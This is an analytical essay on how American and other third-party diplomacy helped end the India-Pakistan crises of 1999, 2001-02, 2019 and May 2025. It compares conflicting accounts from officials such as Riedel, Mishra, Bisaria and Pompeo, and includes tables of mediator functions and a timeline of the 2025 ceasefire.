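Riedel writes that on the morning of the meeting, the CIA's daily brief reported that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons for deployment and possible use. He calls the intelligence "very compelling" but does not describe it. Talbott, slightly more cautious, recalls learning on the eve of Sharif's arrival that Pakistan "might be" preparing its nuclear forces, and hearing of more disturbing reports overnight.

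Clinton asked Sharif whether he knew that his military was readying nuclear missiles. If the intelligence was right, Clinton was telling Sharif what his own army was doing. Talbott writes that Sharif was genuinely surprised. According to Rajghatta's account of Riedel's paper, Sharif seemed taken aback and said that India was probably doing the same. He later denied ordering it.

Pakistanis have disputed this part of the story more than any other. Some Pakistani newspapers alleged that the United States had invented the nuclear threat to force Sharif to retreat. Musharraf's claim that Pakistan could not yet have delivered a nuclear weapon would make the preparations less alarming, if not impossible. Yusuf and Zeb know of no public evidence that Pakistan took steps towards nuclear use in any of its crises with India, though Kargil is not among the five they examine closely.

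In the prologue to a reprint of his paper, *American diplomacy and the 1999 Kargil Summit at Blair House* (2009), Riedel points out that Talbott's account matches his own. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two men worked for the same president and saw the same reports. Both also credit their own administration with preventing a nuclear war, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the danger. Musharraf has a reason to play it down, because their accounts suggest that the army he commanded was preparing nuclear missiles without the prime minister's knowledge. Even if the reports were accurate, the army's intent would be uncertain, since it might have moved missiles out of storage to protect them from an Indian attack.

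The dispute has limited bearing on how the war ended, because Clinton had demanded an unconditional withdrawal for a month before he received these reports, and they did not change his terms. They seem to have made the meeting more urgent. They may also have helped Clinton frighten Sharif, who agreed with him that using even one bomb would be a catastrophe.

### How much had the battlefield already decided?

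Sharif went to Washington because his position was getting worse. Riedel describes him as increasingly desperate, isolated abroad and urgently asking the United States to stop the Indian counterattack. Talbott expected him to open by proposing a ceasefire followed by American-led negotiations, which would have left Pakistani troops on the heights during the talks.

India had not yet retaken all the peaks, however. Its soldiers were attacking uphill against well-dug positions, and their losses were mounting. Riedel feared that India would open a second front on better ground elsewhere along the Line. Sharif was under pressure either way, because he faced a slow defeat on the peaks if India's attacks succeeded and a wider war if they stalled.

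Without Clinton, Pakistan would probably still have lost the heights, but later and after more deaths, and perhaps after India had crossed the Line of Control. The diplomat in Open Magazine divides the credit fairly, saying that India won the war with American support and that the Washington meeting was an important reason it ended. Clashes over individual peaks went on for weeks after the statement.

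Shamshad Ahmad, Pakistan's foreign secretary during the 1999 crisis, gives a different account. *Trump's Boast Rekindles Kargil's Buried Secret*, in Kashmir Times, reports an interview in which he said that Indian and Pakistani envoys had already drafted a deal for a phased withdrawal and a return to the Lahore process. He alleged that someone on the Pakistani side leaked it to the Americans, which brought in Clinton, who imposed harsher terms. If he is right, the United States replaced a settlement that the two countries were about to reach on their own.

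Some of this fits the American record. Sharif showed Clinton a paper along these lines and said it had come from Vajpayee. Ahmad also recalls Berger telling him curtly that Ahmad's boss, Sharif, had accepted everything, and Riedel likewise describes Berger brushing aside Ahmad's attempts to reopen the text. But Sharif explained the deal's collapse differently, telling Clinton that India had agreed to it and then changed its mind. India had good reason to do so if it was winning. Clinton had also been writing and telephoning since early June, so he did not need a leak to bring him in. Ahmad remembers the final text as an order to end the aggression, which does not match the published version.

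### December 2001: a different American problem

On 13 December 2001, five gunmen attacked India's parliament while most of the country's leaders were inside. Twelve people died, including the attackers. India blamed two militant groups based in Pakistan, Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed, and demanded that Pakistan shut both down. Vajpayee ordered the armed forces to mobilise and recalled India's ambassador. Pakistan, where Musharraf was now president, mobilised in response.

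Yusuf and Zeb say that India mobilised nearly 800,000 troops. Alex Stolar's *To the Brink* (2008), which draws on interviews with senior Indian officials, puts the figure at about half a million. The estimates are so far apart that they may measure different things.

The United States could not treat Pakistan as it had in 1999. It was three months into the campaign that followed the attacks of 11 September, and it relied on Pakistan for air bases, its supply route into Afghanistan and troops to catch fleeing Al Qaeda fighters. When India mobilised, Pakistan moved two army corps from the Afghan border to the Indian one. Pakistani officials reminded Washington that a war with India would put the rest of their help in doubt.

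Polly Nayak and Michael Krepon interviewed more than a dozen American officials for a Stimson Center study of the 2001–02 crisis, which Rediff's *When India, Pak nearly went to war* (2006) summarises. One regional specialist told them that managing tension between India and Pakistan had become "a means, not an end", with the aim of keeping policy in Afghanistan on track. The White House and the Pentagon were absorbed in the war there, so Colin Powell, the secretary of state, and his deputy, Richard Armitage, largely handled the crisis.

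According to Yusuf and Zeb, India and Pakistan communicated almost entirely through public statements or third parties, chiefly the United States. Their leaders shook hands at a regional summit in Kathmandu in early January, and officials exchanged papers there, but Mishra told Stolar that nothing could have come of it. Powell assured Pakistan that India would not attack, and said so publicly as early as 23 December.

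### January 2002: a reason to wait

Mishra's recollections make Powell's assurance look rash. Mishra told Stolar that India's Cabinet Committee on Security had unanimously decided to cross the Line of Control and the international border, and that the forces were ready by 6 or 7 January. "It would have been all out war," he said. An Indian officer then serving in Punjab remembered that the attack was set for 11 January.

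American officials sent Musharraf detailed advice on what to say in a speech he was planning. Armitage told India's ambassador in Washington, Lalit Mansingh, that the speech would please India and asked him to wait. Mansingh took this to mean that the United States would guarantee Musharraf's promises. Mishra recalled that the Americans asked Delhi for patience two or three days before the speech, which would have been a day or two before the date the officer gave.

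On 12 January, Musharraf pledged on television that no organisation would be allowed to practise terrorism in the name of Kashmir, and he banned several militant groups. According to Mishra, the cabinet committee then postponed the attack. Vikram Sood, the head of India's external intelligence agency, was less impressed by the speech, but thought Musharraf could do no more and deserved another chance.

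A senior participant's account is the strongest evidence from either crisis that American diplomacy limited the violence. He describes both a plan for much worse violence and the reason for dropping it. He had no motive to flatter Washington, and he played down its role later in the same year. The planned war would also have been dangerous. Indian officers told Stolar that they expected to seize territory, destroy Pakistani forces and probably cut the roads and railways linking north and south Pakistan. That same month, General Khalid Kidwai, who was in charge of Pakistan's nuclear planning, told visiting Italian researchers that the loss of much of Pakistan's territory or armed forces, or its economic strangulation, could bring a nuclear response.

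But other witnesses contradict Mishra. Jaswant Singh, the foreign minister, told Stolar that there had been no risk of a full-scale war, or even of Indian troops crossing the Line, though he declined to dispute Mishra's account of the unanimous decision. Vikram Sood's agency judged that only a short, limited war was possible, and he did not know that anyone on the committee was considering a bigger one. The commando operation that Yusuf and Zeb report for the same month was much smaller than the war Mishra described. Stolar had no access to Indian government documents and calls his conclusions tentative. India probably came close to some kind of attack in January, and the promise of Musharraf's speech probably delayed it, but Mishra is the only named source who describes an all-out war.

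### May and June 2002: the pledge on infiltration

The armies were still in the field on 14 May, when three gunmen attacked an army camp at Kaluchak in Jammu and killed about thirty people, many of them soldiers' wives and children. Eight days later Vajpayee told troops in Kashmir that the time had come for a decisive battle. Pakistan then tested three nuclear-capable missiles in four days.

On 27 May Musharraf gave another televised speech, in which he repeated his promise to stop the export of terrorism and vowed to fight if India attacked. Mishra told Stolar that this speech ended the danger. But the next day Jaswant Singh told the press it was "disappointing and dangerous". Pakistan blacked out towns near the Line at night, fearing air raids, and artillery fire continued. Years later, Mishra was astonished when Stolar told him about the blackouts. If he had privately decided that the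 crisis was over, neither Pakistan nor his own foreign minister seemed to know.

At the end of May the State Department urged Americans in India to leave. Feinstein writes that it had never done so before, though it had already warned Americans against staying in Pakistan because of terrorism. The advice to leave India applied to business visitors as well as tourists, and it hurt the Indian economy.

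The evidence that this cost changed Indian policy is weaker. Mansingh called the advisory an important miscalculation based on a misreading of India's intentions. C.V. Ranganathan, who chaired a board of retired officials that advised the government on security, could not understand why the Americans had taken such a drastic step. Both were irritated, but neither told Stolar that the advisory had made India hold back. If Mishra is right that India stood down after Musharraf's speech of 27 May, the advisory came too late to explain the decision, though it may have given India a reason to ease tensions publicly sooner.

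At a summit in Kazakhstan in early June, Vajpayee refused to meet Musharraf, and Russian President Putin met each separately. Armitage then flew to Islamabad, where he met Musharraf for nearly two hours on 6 June. Musharraf pledged to permanently end the infiltration of militants into Indian Kashmir, and Armitage checked more than once that he had understood the pledge. The two men discussed making it public but, as Nayak and Krepon found, apparently did not settle whom Armitage would tell.

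Armitage took the pledge to Delhi the next day and told reporters that Musharraf had made it to the United States. Pakistan had already made similar promises to India and broken them. Breaking this one would also mean deceiving the United States, on which Musharraf depended for aid and diplomatic support.

Armitage was more careful in private. Mishra recalled that the Americans had been willing to give assurances on Pakistan's behalf in January, but Armitage was "less categorical" in June. Armitage reported what Pakistan was saying and left the Indians to decide what to do about it. Since January, the Kaluchak attack had shown the risk of promising too much on Pakistan's behalf.

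India checked Pakistan's compliance itself. According to Feinstein, it responded only once it was satisfied that Musharraf had ordered a stop to infiltration and that his forces were carrying out the order. Lieutenant General Ved Patankar, who commanded Indian troops in Kashmir, later told the American ambassador that there had been a perceptible dip in infiltration. Within 72 hours of Armitage's visit, India began calling its warships back to port, reopening its airspace to Pakistani aircraft and choosing a new ambassador. Its troops stayed at the border until October.

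### Why India did not attack

American analysts have treated Armitage's visit as the turning point, but the Indian officials Stolar interviewed did not. Mishra said that tension had fallen before Armitage arrived. Singh said that many people claim credit when a complex situation eases. Vikram Sood hardly remembered the visit. He explained that India had made its point, that "you have to live with your neighbor", and that high tension can suddenly turn into something neither side wants.

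Their denials are somewhat less credible because Indian governments dislike admitting to outside mediation. India visibly stepped back straight after Armitage's visit, which suggests that he helped to end the crisis. But according to Mishra, India had decided not to attack ten days earlier. Even so, Pakistani cities were still holding air-raid drills the day before Armitage reached Islamabad, so he may have removed a danger that Mishra had failed to notice.

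Another reason the soldiers gave was that the opportunity had passed. They said India could have attacked in January, before Pakistan was ready. General Sundararajan Padmanabhan, the army chief, said in 2004 that his objectives became harder to achieve each month after that. Patankar expected heavy losses and small gains by the summer. Yusuf and Zeb doubt that India ever had this advantage, because Pakistani bases lie close to the border and Pakistan finished mobilising first.

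If the Indian generals are right, American diplomacy may have had its greatest effect months before Armitage's trip. The speech in January persuaded India only to postpone an attack. While India waited, Pakistan reinforced its defences, and by June the attack had become much less attractive. Armitage accurately told Nayak and Krepon that American diplomacy had given the two governments time to move away from confrontation. On the Indian side, Mishra similarly told Stolar that India was reluctant to go to war and used any opportunity to put it off.

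None of the Indian officials named fear of Pakistan's nuclear weapons as the reason. Singh wrote that a nuclear dimension "just did not exist", and Vikram Sood called Pakistan's threats rhetoric, though his own agency had assumed that any war would have to be short and limited because both countries had the bomb. Officials also have an obvious motive to say that threats did not move them. Pakistanis drew the opposite conclusion. *Islamabad's Nuclear Posture* (2019) quotes Musharraf's memoir, in which he wrote that "the Indians blinked" in the face of Pakistan's mobilisation. It also reports that when Pakistan received intelligence of an Indian attack planned for early June, commanders ordered their troops to counterattack at the first violation of the border.

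Both governments were also performing for the Americans. Mansingh said he worked hard to convince Washington that India was serious. Vikram Sood believed Pakistan held its blackouts largely for an American audience, and he said an Indian blackout drill in Jammu was a message to the United States as well as to Pakistan. Yusuf's theory predicts this competition for the third party's favour. It also makes the crisis harder to interpret, because some of the preparations that alarmed Washington were partly for show.

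### Coercion in 1999, vouching in 2002

The five functions of a mediator appear in very different proportions in the two crises.

| Function | Kargil, 1999 | Stand-off, 2001–02 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Clinton told Sharif about nuclear preparations; Pakistanis dispute that they took place | The Indian officials in Stolar's study do not mention any briefing that changed a decision |
| Carrying messages | Minor, since the two governments had a channel of their own | Important, since they had almost no direct contact |
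| Vouching | Little sign of it | Central: firm in January, weaker in June |
| Penalties | Central: public blame, diplomatic isolation and a delayed loan | The travel advisory hurt India, but probably came after its decision |
| Face-saving cover | Central: Clinton's "personal interest" in the Lahore talks | Musharraf's pledges gave India a reason to stand down |

In 1999 the United States could blame one side. Pakistani soldiers had crossed an agreed line, few countries were willing to defend Pakistan, and Washington did not need its help in a war. Clinton could therefore threaten Sharif without offering him anything of substance. In 2002 India was threatening to attack, but it was also the victim of terrorism, and the United States wanted good relations with both governments. Coercing India would have meant siding with the country that hosted the militants, and coercing Pakistan too hard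 would have endangered the campaign in Afghanistan. The United States instead pressed Musharraf for promises and asked India to believe them.

A promise to stop infiltration is also much harder to enforce than a withdrawal. In 1999 India could see whether Pakistani troops had left the ridges, and once they had gone, the commitment was fulfilled. Musharraf had to keep his June 2002 pledge indefinitely by restraining militants whom Armitage was not sure he could control, and India could detect a violation only after more people had crossed the Line of Control.

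## How did the air clash of February 2019 end?

In 2002 India held its army back while American officials extracted promises from Pakistan. In February 2019 India bombed Pakistani territory twelve days after a terrorist attack, and the United States at first seemed to support India.

On 14 February, a young Kashmiri drove a car full of explosives into a paramilitary convoy at Pulwama, in Indian Kashmir. Jaish-e-Mohammed, one of the two groups India had blamed in 2001, claimed responsibility within hours. India was less than two months from a general election, and its prime minister, Narendra Modi, promised to retaliate.

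### American support for India

Two days later John Bolton, the US national security adviser, spoke to his Indian counterpart, Ajit Doval. Yusuf writes that Bolton reportedly supported India's right to defend itself against cross-border terrorism, while the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, tweeted that the United States stood with India. In Yusuf's view, Washington meant to allow India to "let off steam" and then persuade Pakistan not to hit back, as Washington had done after the Indian raid of 2016.

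Lisa Curtis, then in charge of South Asia at the National Security Council, told South Asian Voices (2022) that the early American statements came across as a green light for an Indian strike. She called this a mistake, and her criticism is more credible because it was aimed at her own administration. It is harder to say whether India would have held back without the statements. Yusuf thinks a firm American demand for restraint would have made the decision to strike much harder. But Modi had an election to win, and he had not told Washington in advance about the 2016 raid.

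Pakistan had asked for a call between Pompeo and its foreign minister, Shah Mehmood Qureshi, but did not get one before India struck. Yusuf attributes this to bureaucratic delay in Washington. Some Pakistanis suspected that the Americans were giving India time to act.

Early on 26 February, twelve Indian jets bombed what India called a Jaish training camp at Balakot, in the Pakistani province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. India claimed to have killed many militants, but satellite images showed little damage. Ajay Bisaria, then India's high commissioner (ambassador) to Pakistan, later conceded in an interview covered by Geo News that India had no proof that the strike had succeeded. India's foreign secretary called it a "non-military preemptive action" against terrorists, wording that the Stimson Center reads as a sign that India did not want to go further.

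Pompeo also called the strike a "counter-terrorism action", which the Stimson Center's *Pulwama/Balakot and The Evolving Role of Third Parties in India-Pakistan Crises* (2020) describes as an unprecedented show of American support. He urged Qureshi to avoid military action. Other American officials told the Pakistanis that India would go no further and advised them not to retaliate.

### Pakistan hits back

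This time Pakistan rejected the advice. Its leaders believed that their restraint in 2016 had taught India that it could attack without being hit in return, and they did not trust what the Americans told them about India's intentions. Pakistan's leaders decided to retaliate without informing Washington, according to Yusuf and Zeb.

Pakistan limited its retaliation. Its air force struck on 27 February, in daylight and only in Indian-held Kashmir. Yusuf and Zeb write that its orders were to lock on to targets but drop its weapons about 500 yards away, to show India what it could have destroyed. Pakistan's foreign ministry said the country had "no intention of escalation" but was ready for it.

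Indian fighters took off to intercept the Pakistani aircraft, and Pakistan shot down one of them, a MiG-21. Its pilot, Wing Commander Abhinandan Varthaman, ejected and landed about seven kilometres inside Pakistani-held Kashmir, where villagers beat him before soldiers took him into custody. According to Pakistani accounts, Pakistan also shot down a second Indian jet. India claimed to have shot down a Pakistani F-16, but the International Crisis Group (2019) found this hard to believe because India offered no evidence.

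Videos of the pilot, bloodied and blindfolded, appeared online within hours. Modi could no longer stop and claim victory, and the American position changed abruptly. Yusuf writes that Pompeo now insisted that both countries "avoid escalation at any cost", and that other governments took the same position.

### The night of 27 February

The fullest account of what followed is in *Anger Management*, a memoir by Bisaria. He was in Delhi that night, and for events in Islamabad he relied on an unnamed diplomat from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. At 5 p.m. the American, British and French ambassadors went to see Pakistan's foreign secretary, Tehmina Janjua. At 5.45 she interrupted the meeting to read out a message from the army that India had pointed nine missiles at Pakistan, to be launched at any time that day. She asked the ambassadors to report this to their capitals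 and to urge India not to escalate. One of them recommended that Pakistan tell India directly, and later that evening Pakistan summoned India's acting high commissioner to do so.

Around midnight Pakistan's high commissioner telephoned Bisaria to say the prime minister, Imran Khan, wanted to talk to Modi. Bisaria checked with his superiors and replied that Modi was not available at that hour. He offered to pass on any urgent message himself, but nobody called back.

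The two countries' security chiefs may have had more success. A Reuters investigation, printed in the South China Morning Post's *Kashmir conflict*, found that Doval had spoken that evening over a secure line to Asim Munir, the head of Pakistan's main intelligence agency, and told him that India was prepared to escalate. But Yusuf and Zeb write that the two sides had no significant direct contact. If Reuters is right, India and Pakistan needed the United States less as a messenger than Yusuf and Zeb suggest.

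Accounts of the missile threat vary. A Pakistani minister and a Western diplomat told Reuters that India had threatened to fire six missiles, and the minister said Pakistan had promised to fire three for every Indian one. An Indian official told Reuters that the government knew of no such threat. Modi spoke of twelve missiles at an election rally in April, according to CISS, a Pakistani think tank. The NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, has asked whether the threat was a bluff. But Khan told parliament the next day that there had been a threat of a missile attack overnight, so Pakistan evidently took it seriously. None of Reuters' sources suggested that the missiles were nuclear.

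Bolton and Pompeo were in Hanoi, where President Trump was meeting the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un. Reuters reported that Bolton was on the phone to Doval into the early hours and that Pompeo later called both sides. According to Bisaria, the American and British envoys in Delhi came back overnight to tell India's foreign secretary that Pakistan would return the pilot and act on India's complaints about terrorism. On the morning of 28 February, Trump told reporters in Hanoi that he had "reasonably decent news". Khan announced the release in parliament that afternoon, and Varthaman returned home on the evening of 1 March. Bisaria also recounts, in passages reported by the Kashmir Observer, that Pakistan had refused to let an Indian aircraft collect the pilot because of how it would look.

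### Why Pakistan released the pilot so quickly

Pakistan would have had to return Varthaman eventually under the Geneva Conventions, as NDTV pointed out in *How The US, UAE And Saudi Arabia Put Pressure On Pakistan* (2019), so only the speed of his release needs explaining.

Khan called the release a "peace gesture". Yusuf and Zeb write that the idea came from the army chief, General Qamar Javed Bajwa, and that Pakistan wanted to end the clash while it had the advantage, after showing that it would answer an Indian strike. They quote Brigadier Zahir Kazmi, an arms-control adviser in the body that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, who called it "a deliberate de-escalatory move, not a concession".

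Yusuf gave the United States more credit in May 2019, when he wrote that it had "persuaded Pakistan to announce his release". He then went to work for Khan's government, and in 2026 he and Zeb called the decision voluntary, though they accepted that American prodding played a part. He may have learned more in office, but working for the government also gave him a reason to prefer the view that Pakistan made its own choice.

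Indian leaders credit India's missile threat with ending the clash. Modi said in a campaign speech that without the pilot's release there would have been a "night of bloodshed", and Bisaria concluded that India's coercive diplomacy had worked. Khan's midnight call suggests he was alarmed. But an unnamed Pakistani foreign ministry official told a newspaper that Bisaria had exaggerated to make Modi look strong. Modi also had a motive to exaggerate, since he was campaigning for votes.

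American pressure is hard to separate from the Indian threat because much of it consisted of relaying that threat. According to Bisaria, the American and British envoys in Delhi worked with their colleagues in Islamabad to convince Pakistan that India was serious. Yusuf and Zeb mention a report that Bolton warned Pakistan that India would fire if Pakistan did not free the pilot by a deadline. Curtis recalls a larger American role, in which senior officials worked through a plan with both sides to reduce tensions. Trump's remark in Hanoi shows only that he knew what was coming.

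Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also had influence in Islamabad, and Bisaria writes that India used both to send Pakistan the same warnings. NDTV reported that the Emirati crown prince, Mohamed bin Zayed, tweeted on the evening of 28 February that he had called both prime ministers. A Saudi minister, Adel al-Jubeir, planned to fly to Islamabad the next day with a message from his crown prince. By then Khan had announced the release, so the visit cannot explain it, although earlier private messages might have helped. Indian diplomats quoted in the BBC's *How backchannels and US mediators pulled India and Pakistan back* (2025) still count Saudi mediation among the diplomatic efforts of 2019, alongside American and British pressure and a direct line between the two national security advisers.

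Witnesses disagree most about China. Curtis said China sided with Pakistan and gave it information that contributed to the escalation. Bisaria recalled that China offered to send a deputy minister to both capitals, which India declined, and that President Xi Jinping told Khan China would not favour Pakistan over India. If Curtis is right, the outside powers were no longer meeting one of Yusuf's conditions for successful mediation, that they work together.

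The explanations for the pilot's release are largely compatible. Pakistan had achieved what it wanted from its retaliation, and the missile threat made waiting dangerous. Sood notes that India helped by making the pilot's return its main demand, which Pakistan could easily meet. This gave both governments an off-ramp, a way to stop fighting that their leaders could accept. Khan could appear magnanimous, and Modi could say that he had forced Pakistan to give in.

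The off-ramp also depended on luck. India had warned, through the United States and Britain, that it would escalate if Varthaman were harmed, and the villagers who caught him could easily have killed him. The Stimson Center gave more credit to this "fortunate off-ramp" than to American engagement. Tellis (2019), in *A Smoldering Volcano*, similarly thought that "propitious political circumstances" had made the crisis manageable.

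### Did Pompeo help avert a nuclear war?

Pompeo made a much bigger claim in his own memoir, *Never Give an Inch*. In passages quoted in Biswas's *India and Pakistan came close to nuclear war*, he recalls that an Indian counterpart woke him in Hanoi, believing Pakistan had begun preparing its nuclear weapons for a strike. India was considering an escalation of its own. Pompeo asked him to do nothing for the moment and called Bajwa, who denied it and said he believed India was preparing its own nuclear weapons. Pompeo writes that American officials took a few hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war.

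Bisaria later wrote that Pompeo had overstated both the nuclear danger and the American role, the BBC reports. But Bisaria's book seems to support part of Pompeo's story. According to Geo News, it says that India's foreign minister, Sushma Swaraj, called Pompeo in the middle of the night because she feared that Pakistan was about to use nuclear weapons. Bisaria may have been repeating Pompeo, whose memoir came out first. Pompeo's memory is also imperfect. Dawn's *US ‘prevented’ South Asia nuclear war in 2019, claims Pompeo* (2023) notes that he refers to his Indian counterpart as "he", although Swaraj was a woman.

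Bolton's account is more damaging because he was with Pompeo in Hanoi, made many of the calls himself, and could have claimed a share of the credit. Instead, he wrote in his memoir, quoted in ThePrint's *India-Pakistan Balakot tensions were never really a crisis 'in substance'*, that the crisis had passed perhaps because there had never really been one. In *Disingenuous Narratives*, Faheem, a retired air vice-marshal, objects from the Pakistani side that Pompeo leaves out the order of events, which readers need to judge who caused what.

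Yusuf put the risk of nuclear war in 2019 at "extremely low". Pakistan's only nuclear signals were a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear weapons, and a pointed remark about the meeting from the army's spokesman. India reportedly had a nuclear-armed submarine at sea, which might have alarmed Pakistan, but no one has produced evidence that either country prepared to use a nuclear weapon.

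Pompeo admits that he does not know how close the two countries came to nuclear war. He probably helped to correct a false alarm, which was useful because a government that expects a nuclear attack may do something drastic. If so, this is the clearest case so far of a mediator supplying information that the rivals lacked. But Pompeo does not say what India was planning or whether it dropped the plan because of his call. Sood allows for some exaggeration in Pompeo's account but still considers the American intervention critical in giving both sides a way out.

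| Claim | Named witnesses | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Early American statements looked like a green light | Curtis | |
| India threatened to fire missiles | Modi afterwards; Khan spoke of a threat | A Pakistani minister and a Western diplomat; an Indian official knew of no threat |
| Janjua read out a warning about nine missiles | | A diplomat who spoke to Bisaria |
| Khan tried to call Modi | Bisaria, who took the call from Pakistan's envoy | |
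| Doval and Munir spoke directly | | An Indian government source and a Western diplomat |
| American calls calmed the crisis | Pompeo and Curtis; Bolton doubts there was much of a crisis | Five sources who spoke to Reuters |
| The Emirati crown prince called both leaders | Mohamed bin Zayed | A Pakistani minister said the UAE intervened |
| Each side feared that the other was preparing nuclear weapons | Pompeo, perhaps supported by Bisaria | |

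### What it cost to lean towards India

On 26 February the United States told Pakistan that India would go no further, but Pakistan did not believe it. Kydd's theory of biased mediators predicts this, because the assurance came from a friend of India. On 27 February the United States said that India was ready to escalate. The theory predicts that Pakistan would doubt this too, but Pakistan already had its own intelligence about the missiles and did not need to trust Washington. The American bias towards India did the most damage when Pakistan had no other source of information.

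A neutral mediator might also have failed. Pakistan's leaders did not want to repeat 2016 and might have retaliated whatever Washington told them. A stronger argument is that the United States missed its chance before the Balakot strike, when it chose not to use its influence in Delhi to restrain India. It changed course only after both air forces had attacked, which was too late to prevent that escalation but in time to help end the crisis.

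America's closeness to India did have some advantages. Curtis thinks Pakistan still turned to the United States partly because the Americans, unlike the Chinese, had some leverage over India. The Americans could also make it easier for Modi to stop. Yusuf writes that they pressed Pakistan to crack down on Jaish and revived an effort at the UN to list its leader, Masood Azhar, as a terrorist, which India had long wanted. China had blocked the listing for years, but the effort eventually succeeded.

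Pakistan trusted Washington less as an honest broker after the crisis. It had also ignored American advice, shot down an Indian jet and ended the crisis on terms it liked. Yusuf and Zeb worry that this experience could convince Pakistan's leaders that they can control escalation without American help.

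## Who brought about the ceasefire of May 2025?

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in a meadow popular with tourists at Pahalgam, in Indian Kashmir. Survivors said the attackers had picked out Hindu men. The Resistance Front, an offshoot of Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed the attack and then withdrew the claim. India blamed Pakistan, but Pakistan denied involvement and proposed a joint investigation, which India refused.

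After the Indian strikes of 2016 and 2019, most observers expected Modi to use force again. India first put pressure on Pakistan through its water supply, suspending the Indus Waters Treaty on 23 April. The treaty had divided the two countries' shared rivers since 1960 and had survived every earlier crisis. Pakistan replied that it would treat any diversion of water as an act of war, closed its airspace to Indian aircraft and stopped trade.

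### The limits that India and Pakistan crossed

Early on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure. Seven were in or near Pakistani Kashmir, but the other two, at Muridke and Bahawalpur, were in the heartland of Punjab, Pakistan's most important province. India had not attacked so deep in Punjab since the 1971 war. Clary also found in *Four Days in May* that India used cruise missiles against Pakistan for the first time, though it avoided Pakistani military targets.

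Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft within hours. It claimed six at the time, and Clary found supporting evidence for up to four. Pakistan's military now claims eight, according to Pakistan Link's *India's Quest for Narrative Dominance over 2025 Conflict Finds No Takers* (2026). The fighting could have ended there, since India had hit its targets and Pakistan had inflicted losses in return. Tanvi Madan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wondered in the BBC's report whether stronger American pressure at that point would have prevented what followed. But Pakistan's leaders apparently decided they had not done enough to deter another Indian attack.

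India said that Pakistan sent drones and missiles against fifteen places the following night. India responded with drone attacks on Pakistani air defences, including a radar in Lahore, and said it was matching Pakistan's intensity. Pakistan publicly denied having attacked, so to Pakistanis the drones over Lahore looked like fresh aggression. A ceasefire that had held along the Line of Control since 2021 also collapsed. Clary counts more than 50 deaths from the firing there, possibly most of the conflict's dead.

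On the last night, 9–10 May, both sides attacked air bases. India struck at least eleven military sites across Pakistan, where its missiles cratered runways and hit hangars. Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India for the first time. According to McClafferty, two nuclear states had never before exchanged missile strikes on each other's territory. Clary found almost no visible damage on the Indian side, though Indian officials admitted to limited damage at four bases.

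Both countries still limited the fighting. Clary found no evidence that either sent a piloted aircraft into the other's airspace. Their armies did not fight along the border south of Kashmir, their navies did not open fire, and neither attacked the nuclear facilities that a 1988 agreement protects.

### Why Washington stepped in

On 8 May, the US vice president, JD Vance, told Fox News that the United States would not get involved in a war that was "fundamentally none of our business". The next day he called Modi to urge him to de-escalate.

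The United States had been more involved than Vance suggested. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, had been calling officials in both countries since 6 May. Then, on the morning of 9 May in Washington, US officials received intelligence that they described to CNN's Treene as alarming (*Vance called Indian prime minister to encourage ceasefire talks*). They would not say what it was, but said it persuaded Vance, Rubio and the White House chief of staff that the United States had to do more. Vance and Rubio took a plan to President Trump, and Vance called the Indian prime minister at noon.

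Vance called Modi about five hours before the first explosion at Nur Khan, an air base near Pakistan's nuclear planning headquarters, and about ten hours before Pakistan announced that its National Command Authority would meet. The New York Times linked American alarm to the Indian strike on the base, and others have pointed to the announcement, but these events can explain only why American diplomacy became more urgent overnight.

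McClafferty cites a later Wall Street Journal report that American intelligence suggested India had launched a BrahMos, a fast cruise missile that Pakistan believes can carry a nuclear warhead. India says its BrahMos missiles are conventional. This explanation is also incomplete, because debris found in Pakistan indicates that India had already used the BrahMos on 7 May. Another launch would have been more worrying if the Americans were unsure of its target or warhead. If the report refers to the strikes later that night, it cannot explain Vance's call, which came before them.

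Clary, writing before that report appeared, considered two other possibilities. The Americans may have seen Pakistan preparing ballistic missiles, although he doubted that conventional missiles alone would have alarmed them so much. Or they may have detected a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, as such changes had drawn them into earlier crises. He had no direct evidence of such a change, and no official has confirmed it.

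Vance's warning of a "dramatic escalation" was accurate, whatever intelligence it was based on, but it did not prevent one. Reuters journalists Shah, Shahzad and colleagues, who interviewed 14 people to reconstruct the crisis, found that Modi was non-committal. He told Vance that India would answer any Pakistani escalation with even greater force. Vance also outlined a way to de-escalate that the Americans thought Pakistan would accept. At about the same hour, Pakistan's military spokesman was publicly rejecting calls for de-escalation and promising that India would "take a hit".

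### From Vance's call to Trump's announcement

Times in the table are in Pakistan time, which is half an hour behind India and was then nine hours ahead of Washington. The table draws mainly on Clary, McClafferty and a longer version of the Reuters reconstruction, published in BusinessWorld as *How India and Pakistan pulled back from the brink*.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 May, 21:00 | Vance calls Modi | Treene |
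| About 23:30 | Indian air defences intercept a missile near Sirsa, in northern India | Clary |
| 10 May, 1:10 | India begins its strikes, or Pakistani missiles start arriving at Indian air bases | McClafferty for the first; Indian officials, in Clary, for the second |
| 2:09 | First explosion at Nur Khan | BusinessWorld |
| By 5:00 | Pakistan announces an operation against Indian bases | BusinessWorld |
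| About 7:30 | Reports that Pakistan's prime minister has called a meeting of the National Command Authority | Clary |
| Before 8:00 | Rubio speaks to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir | Clary |
| 8:45 | Pakistan's DGMO tries the hotline; his Indian counterpart does not take the call | Clary, from an Indian timeline |
| 10:30 | Pakistan's defence minister denies that a nuclear meeting is planned; Indian officials begin a briefing at which they offer to stop if Pakistan does | Clary |
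| By 11:00 | Rubio has spoken to India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar | Clary |
| After 11:30 | Pakistan asks again for a hotline call, through its mission in Delhi | Clary |
| 12:45 | The two DGMOs speak briefly | McClafferty |
| 15:00 | The DGMOs agree to stop firing at 16:30 | McClafferty |
| 16:55 | Trump announces the ceasefire | McClafferty |
| 17:30 | India announces it | McClafferty |

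Rubio also spoke that morning to Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, at a time that none of these accounts gives.

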